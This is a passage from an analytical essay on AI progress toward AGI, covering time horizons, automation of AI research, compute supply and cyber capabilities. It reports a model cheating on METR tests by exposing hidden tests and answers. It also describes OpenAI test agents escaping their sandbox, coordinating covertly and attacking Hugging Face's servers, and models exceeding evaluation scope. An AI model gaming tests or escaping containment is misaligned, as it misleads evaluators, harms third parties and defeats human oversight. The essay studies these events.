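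AI systems do much worse when they have to decide what a good answer would be. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, though the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These were only two case studies, and later models might have done better. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

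OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents inside the company's laboratory completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The table combines success rates by kind of work from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the table's broad categories overlap with the narrower ones.

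| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

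AI's abilities are uneven even within a single profession, including programming, which is supposedly one of its strengths. The figures are also hard to compare over time, because researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. If they now delegate harder work, the rise since March understates the progress.

### Why time horizons have become hard to measure

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon became the best-known measure of progress towards AGI because it doubled every few months and because hours of work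 are easier to grasp than benchmark points.

By 2026 the best models could do nearly all of the tasks in METR's test set. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set because so few of its tasks are that long. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model submitted code that would reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. Counting them as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have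 solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). They add longer and more open-ended tasks, for which METR estimated how long a person would take. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

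Models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a week-long time horizon in software and still fail almost completely at a task that METR's employees do routinely.

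A working week is also far longer than the tasks that agents reliably complete inside AI companies. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies that agents there succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours or a little less, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

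Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about the present and the future. His figures support this for readers who think a week-long horizon means AI can do a job unsupervised for a week. But part of the gap between the charts and real work comes from how METR measures task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That could explain a tenfold difference, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would make up a factor of four in about seven months. Naam's stronger point is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the charts predict, so progress on real work may not follow the same trend even with a delay.

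### What experts expected to come first

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about the order in which AI will master particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first survey, in which 352 researchers estimated when AI would outperform humans. Their median forecasts were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving trucks, 2031 for working in retail, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for performing surgery. The forecasts for research in mathematics and in AI were later still.

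The forecasters were right that language tasks would come early, though AI could write essays somewhat sooner than they predicted. Their largest mistake was underestimating AI's progress in mathematics, now one of its strongest subjects. They may have ranked tasks by how few people can do them, but how easily an answer can be checked has mattered more. Working in a shop requires little training, but it involves physical dexterity and many small judgements that no computer can score.

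By 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, they expected AI to be able to do several programming tasks within a few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a website that processes payments from scratch, or obtain a language model and adapt it to a new purpose without help. The survey's median date for machines to be able to do every task was 2047, but its median date for them to be able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of a question can move the answers by decades. The surveys are better evidence about which tasks AI will master early or late than about the dates when it will do so.

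### How far AI research could be automated before AGI

AI research matters more than most entries in such a ranking because an AI that is good at it can help improve its own weaker abilities. AI is also unusually well suited to this research, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. The researchers who expected their own jobs to be among the last to be automated may have been thinking of developing ideas rather than programming.

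In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern needs much supervision. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agents required human intervention more than half the time on tasks of four to eight hours and rarely did high-level planning.

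OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months rather than lose access to the best coding agents. The same staff credited the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor mostly to people. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

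Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the increase is more informative than the 26% figure, and even the increase depends on the models judging consistently. The percentage also doesn't measure whether research sped up. If people could have done the AI-led projects just as quickly, the next model will not arrive any sooner.

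The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

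This was a marked change from the summer. Anthropic requires stronger precautions if two years of progress happen in a single year, and it said in an August report that its models had not reached that level, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same report and judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

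Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably, but a sustained doubling remains unproven.

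Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came partly from informal polls and may be much too high. But even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speedup is then

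1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, progress doubles. Making the AI infinitely fast at that 55% would raise the speedup only from 2 to 2.2, because the remaining 45% would take as long as before. Further acceleration has to come mainly from using AI for more of the work, such as choosing research directions, or from getting more computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more data.

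AI could do all of AI research before it counts as AGI, since that work does not require every human ability, such as teaching children or negotiating a treaty. The remaining gaps might then close quickly. In the example, AI learns to choose research directions in 2034 and then lacks only the ability to learn on the job. If progress doubled in speed from that point, AGI would arrive in 2036 instead of 2038, and the average lead of the other five abilities would fall from 8.4 years to 6.4. A much larger speedup could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research makes capability grow very rapidly. This could shrink the last gap to months, but it would not shorten the leads that had built up before 2034.

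### Many services or one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different picture of the years before AGI. He argued that developers will automate the tasks of AI research one at a time because each step pays for itself. The automated tools then make it cheaper to develop AI for other jobs. Each resulting system provides a service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with a limited task and a limited budget. At the end point, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, the services can together do anything people want done, including developing new services, but no single system needs to have all the abilities or pursue goals of its own.

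The main objection is that one general agent might work better than many specialised services. Knowledge from one field often helps in another, and a company that buys 50 specialised services has to divide its work among them and combine the results. Customers may also want a system that can pursue a vague goal for months. A general agent could then outsell specialised services even if they were safer and existed first.

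As of late 2026, each side has been partly right. A single model such as GPT-6 Astra can write programs, prove theorems and draft legal documents, so developers did not build a separate system for each job. But people use these models in a way closer to Drexler's picture, with the work divided into services. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Each agent had a limited job, and people set the priorities.

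If AGI came as a single general agent, a particular release might be the first that could do everything, though people would argue about which one it was. A collection of services would reach AGI when someone offered the last missing service. In the example, that service is learning on the job, and its arrival in 2038 might attract less attention than automated programming had in 2028.

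## Computing hardware, data centres and power

Hardware limits the date of AGI more directly than any other background technology, because AGI cannot arrive before there are enough chips to train it but could arrive without useful humanoid robots or fusion power. Hardware also limits how many copies of an AGI can run at once, and whoever owns the chips can decide who uses those copies.

### Hardware overhang and its opposite

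Kokotajlo describes both a hardware overhang, where the chips to run many copies of AGI are ready before the software, and a hardware underhang, where researchers understand how to build AGI before the necessary hardware exists. An underhang could happen if AGI needed expensive chips designed for one particular kind of program. Developers then could not immediately copy the AGI onto many other machines or quickly build an improved version.

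Which of these happens depends partly on what had delayed AGI. If it was a missing idea, such as how to make AI learn on the job, companies would keep buying chips for other uses while researchers looked for the idea, and that hardware would be ready when they found it. If it was a lack of computing power, developers would train AGI almost as soon as they had enough, and would have less to spare. They would still have some, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

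### How many copies the training cluster could run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

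If training lasts for a time T, the cluster of chips performs 6ND/T operations a second. Suppose the developer then uses the whole cluster to run the finished model. The number of tokens it generates each second is

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

The number of AI workers that a training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more computation to run but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. With 50 trillion training tokens (D = 5 × 10¹³) and 100 days of training, the cluster can generate about 17 million tokens a second. If each AI worker produces 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 350,000 workers.

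Fifty tokens a second is much faster than human thought, which Epoch AI estimates at about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that speed, an AI worker running day and night would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. But AI seems to need more tokens for the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or between 0.8 and 8 million for an eight-hour day. One AI worker in the calculation is therefore roughly equal to one human employee, at least in software.

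The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | AI workers |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 350,000 |
| Chips reach 10% of their top speed when generating text and 50% in training | 70,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the computation used in training | 700,000 |
| Each worker needs ten times as many tokens | 35,000 |
| Each job needs four agents | 87,000 |
| All four changes together | 3,500 |

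Chips are less efficient at generating text because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that they reach between 5% and 30% of their top speed. Reinforcement learning raises the number of AI workers a developer could run, because the developer needs a cluster twice as large to finish training in the same 100days. Long reasoning lowers the number because the model uses more tokens on each job. Giving a job to several agents that check each other's work also lowers it. Even 3,500 AI workers would be a large addition to AI research, since the leading AI companies together employ only around 10,000 people.

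Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* reached a far higher figure. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computation could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware, and their number might reach billions. The same calculation for the 350,000 workers gives about 95,000 years, roughly 3,000 times less.

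The gap comes entirely from the assumed ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute needed to run it. To match Karnofsky's ratio at 50 tokens a second, the model in the example would have to train on about 170 quadrillion tokens. That is far more text than the internet holds, so most of the training would have to be practice on tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a figure between the two in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

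### Chips outside the training cluster

A developer could also use the chips that serve its customers. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models. It estimated that this capacity could replace about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

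OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Smaller AI companies probably used much of the rest, along with systems that generate images or recommend products. Many of the chips doing this other work could run an AGI instead if their owners found that more profitable. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open models. The 171 million figure exceeds the number of workers in the United States.

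Customers might not pay for that many digital employees. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion would pay for only 5.2 million full-time digital employees at the price of a top model. A hundred million AI researchers also might not make progress a hundred times faster than a million. Epoch AI warns that progress may depend on how well people or AIs can divide research into pieces and combine the results.

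The number of copies can also rise without new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If that rate continued, an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour to run at first would cost about $77 an hour after one year and $6 after two. An underhang might then last only a year or two. But the estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

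### What companies are building

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and for how fast chips communicate with each other, so counting operations alone would understate the growth in the number of agent copies that could run.

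The largest data centres are growing at a similar pace. In September 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, largely because newer chips do more computation per watt. The site with the most power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

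AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the total would reach 60 gigawatts by December 2027, with 10 for the leading company. That company would need about ten data centres the size of New Carlisle, at roughly one gigawatt each. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to reaching one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years. So if AGI arrives in four years, construction has not yet started on many of the data centres that will run it.

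Memory is in especially short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. Factories could make more processors for AI by making fewer for phones and laptops, but little of this memory or packaging is left to divert. Memory makers have switched production from ordinary memory to the kind AI uses, which has raised prices for other buyers. The newsletter kenhuangus predicts that supply will ease in 2028 or 2029, though shortages of the best memory may last into 2030.

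Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow within months, which would leave them more dependent on lenders and investors. It later looked at Anthropic's finances and judged that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth.

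According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, present trends could feasibly continue to the end of the decade. The largest models of 2030 would then use 1,000 times as much computation as the largest in 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The most likely causes of a slowdown are nervous investors, strict regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

### Whether growth will slow before AGI

The leading AI companies have increased their computing faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it, but they cannot do so for long. A thousandfold increase in their computing over five years would mean fourfold growth each year. If the world's computing grows 2.5-fold a year and they start with a quarter of it, they will be using all of it in about three years. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that growth beyond that point would require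 an economic transformation. AI would have to earn enough to justify devoting a much larger part of the economy to chips and power.

Slower growth in computation could delay AGI by many years. If AGI needs 1,000 times the computation of present models, developers will reach that level in five years with computation growing fourfold a year, and in seven and a half with it growing 2.5-fold. If budgets stop growing and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, they will need 20 years. The gap between five and 20 years is nearly as large as the gap between the early and late forecasts for AGI. Better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and if the main obstacle is a missing idea, more computation may not help at all.

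Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, went further and argued that hardware will probably keep AGI from transforming the economy for decades. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in wide use. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- a 60% chance that researchers find the algorithms
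- a 40% chance that AIs can learn jobs faster than humans do
- a 16% chance that running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour
- a 60% chance of cheap and capable robots
- a 46% chance that the world builds enough chips and power stations
- a 38% chance of avoiding five kinds of disruption, including regulation and war (five steps combined)

The product is 0.4%.

The 16% is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 chips. They expected better chips to cut this at most a hundredfold within 15 years, because six earlier improvements to the transistor had taken 12 to 40 years to get from prototype to mass production. They gave any replacement for silicon transistors, such as optical or quantum computers, a 0.3% chance of being ready in time. The rest of the saving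 would have to come from software that needs far less computation than the brain.

The 46% estimate took into account how much hardware a large AI workforce might need. Nvidia was producing about a million A100 chips, or their equivalent, each year from about 20,000 silicon wafers. AGI might need from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. New chip factories take three to five years to build, thermal power stations about four and nuclear ones about ten.

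The cost estimate now looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost between $1 and $10 for GPT-5 to do a software task that takes a person an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did foresee cheap AI that was better at some tasks than others, and the abilities that AI still lacks may be expensive. But AI now does much skilled work with a tiny fraction of the computation they attributed to the brain, so the brain seems a poor guide to what the missing abilities will cost.

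Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also too cautious about supply, at least so far. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, and an H100 is considerably more powerful than an A100. In the leading AI supercomputers that Epoch AI studied, growth in computing power came equally from more chips and better ones. If the same is true of the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing capacity sold worldwide, the number of chips is rising by about 60% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 10% chance that wafer production could grow at about that rate for 15 years, and the industry has kept up that pace for only a few years.

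The 46% also understates how much the two hardware steps depend on each other. If an AGI cost less than $25 an hour to run, companies could make money from nearly every chip they bought, and investors would be eager to pay for factories. But raising the two probabilities to 60% and 80% increases the final result to only 2.6%, because the other steps keep it low. Some of those steps matter less for AGI itself, which needs neither robots nor wide use. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about hardware but wrong about algorithms, AGI could still arrive well before 2043 in an underhang, with only a few very expensive copies.

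### Ownership, monitoring and export controls

Private companies owned about 80% of the AI supercomputer capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 data, up from 40% in 2019. The company that develops an AGI may not own the chips that run it. Oracle owns the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Control over an AGI's running copies could therefore be divided between the company that trained the model and the company that can switch off the power.

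Since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI). The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it had built only about 150 of them by late 2022. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips. This concentration has let the United States limit sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee. The controls give China a strong reason to develop its own suppliers, so the controls may be less effective if AGI comes late.

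Concentration also makes monitoring easier. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Inspectors with a legal right of entry, which Epoch AI lacks, could learn much more. It would be easier for them to detect an AGI being trained than one being run. On Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI, 1,000 H100 equivalents could do the work of about 15,000 people, or about 800 people at the low end of the range. A data centre that small would be hard to identify from the air.

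With sales growing this fast, cutting off new chips would soon leave the world with much less computing capacity than it would otherwise have had. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold in the past year make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold. If sales stopped today, the world would have 40% as much capacity in a year as it would have had otherwise, and 16% as much in two years. A war over Taiwan could also cut supply, even if nobody intended it to, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. A halt in supply could delay an AGI that needs a larger cluster than anyone has built. In an overhang, where existing chips are already enough for AGI, better software would still let those chips run more copies.

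## Cyberattack, cyberdefence and encryption

Owning the chips gives a company control over an AGI only if the company can keep intruders out of its computers. AI is now good at breaking into computers, which is the clearest case of a dangerous capability arriving before people agree that AGI exists.

### What AI can attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one that imitates a company's network, where an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version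 of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, though with so few attempts the difference could be luck. The later version also completed a second range, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

Real networks are harder to attack than test ranges, where the AI starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

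AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Over the four years to the early date for AGI, an eight-month doubling time would lengthen the horizon 64-fold, and a 4.7-month one about 1,200-fold. Both trends are now hard to check, because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt.

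Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to reach it. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI limited these abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

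OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether Astra had crossed it, so outside tests are a useful check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware in which no flaws had been planted. Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%.

Restricted access gives defenders only a limited head start. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can often remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model once it is published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the lag stayed the same, an open model as good at hacking as Astra would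 appear between January and April 2027, more than three years before the early date for AGI. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI had given the agents 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that its models had never solved. Agents stuck on these began looking for solutions elsewhere. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had intended them to work alone. From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private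 data. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Some recognised that they were probably exceeding their instructions but carried on, while others refused to take part. Most already had the answers to their exercises but wrongly believed that the scoring system required more, so the attack did not improve their scores.

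Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, although in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

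The test conditions made an attack more likely. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and was not running its monitoring system on these tests. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce such attempts more than a hundredfold. But other tests had similar problems. AISI told OpenAI in August that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine evaluation in 19 cases. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

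### Whether attack or defence gains more

A defender has to find and fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes many steps, and that defenders may notice any of them. If each step of AISI's 32-step attack carried an independent 5% chance of detection, the attacker would finish unnoticed 19% of the time. At 10% per step, this would fall to 3%. Detection helps only if someone responds in time, however, and AI agents can complete many steps before a person reads the first alert.

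Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defence depends on how much both sides invest. At low levels, more investment helps attackers because they get better at finding gaps in the defence. At high levels, it helps defenders because they can close nearly all the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected progress in AI to have the same effect as greater investment, because it lets each side find more software flaws.

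A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. The expected number that attackers can still use is

100 × p × (1 − p)

This number rises until p reaches 50% and then falls, but it applies only to computers whose owners install the fixes. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it corrects, so on a computer that never receives updates they can use every flaw that either side has found, a total of 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²).

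| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on an updated computer | Usable flaws on a computer never updated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 95% | 5 | Nearly 100 |

Better AI eventually makes updated computers safer and neglected ones almost defenceless. Hospitals, factories and power stations often run old equipment that is hard to update or that the manufacturer no longer supports.

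In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. If attackers also found 77%, independently of the defenders, they could still use 30 of every 100 flaws. If both sides used the same AI and found the same flaws, attackers could use only the 16 that defenders had found but not patched. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

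*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how AI can burden defenders with plausible but false reports of flaws, which take seconds to write and hours for an expert to check. Attackers can also hide new flaws in proposed fixes, which by one estimate costs a thousandth as much as defending against it. They can attack defensive agents through instructions hidden in the material those agents read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hospitals and other critical services need proof that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers can use anything that works.

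Healey (2021) argued in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers had held the advantage for decades and that defenders needed innovations that work across the whole internet. One candidate is rewriting old software in memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from reading or changing parts of memory it should not touch. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing most new code in these languages.

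Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It has been too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying DARPA's 54 million lines would take more than 100,000 person-years. AI's strength in mathematics could greatly reduce this work, because a computer can check each proof automatically. However, a proof doesn't correct mistakes in the specification, and neither method stops an attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password.

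Defence has much better prospects if AGI arrives late, provided that people use the extra time to improve it. In four years AI could find and fix most of the flaws in widely used software, but much old equipment would still be running, so attackers would probably have the advantage against poorly maintained systems. Twenty-four years would be enough to replace most of that equipment.

Even then, an AGI might find flaws that earlier AI had missed. If attackers with AGI found 80 of 100 flaws, and defenders with older tools independently found 20, attackers could on average use the 64 they had found and defenders had missed. If the defenders had the AGI and the attackers had the older tools, that number would fall to four. Access to the best AI may therefore matter more than whether AI in general favours attack or defence.

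### One holder of AGI or several

An AGI's weights would be stored in files, and anyone who stole a copy could run the AGI without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in under five hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited all outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days, giving defenders more time to notice.

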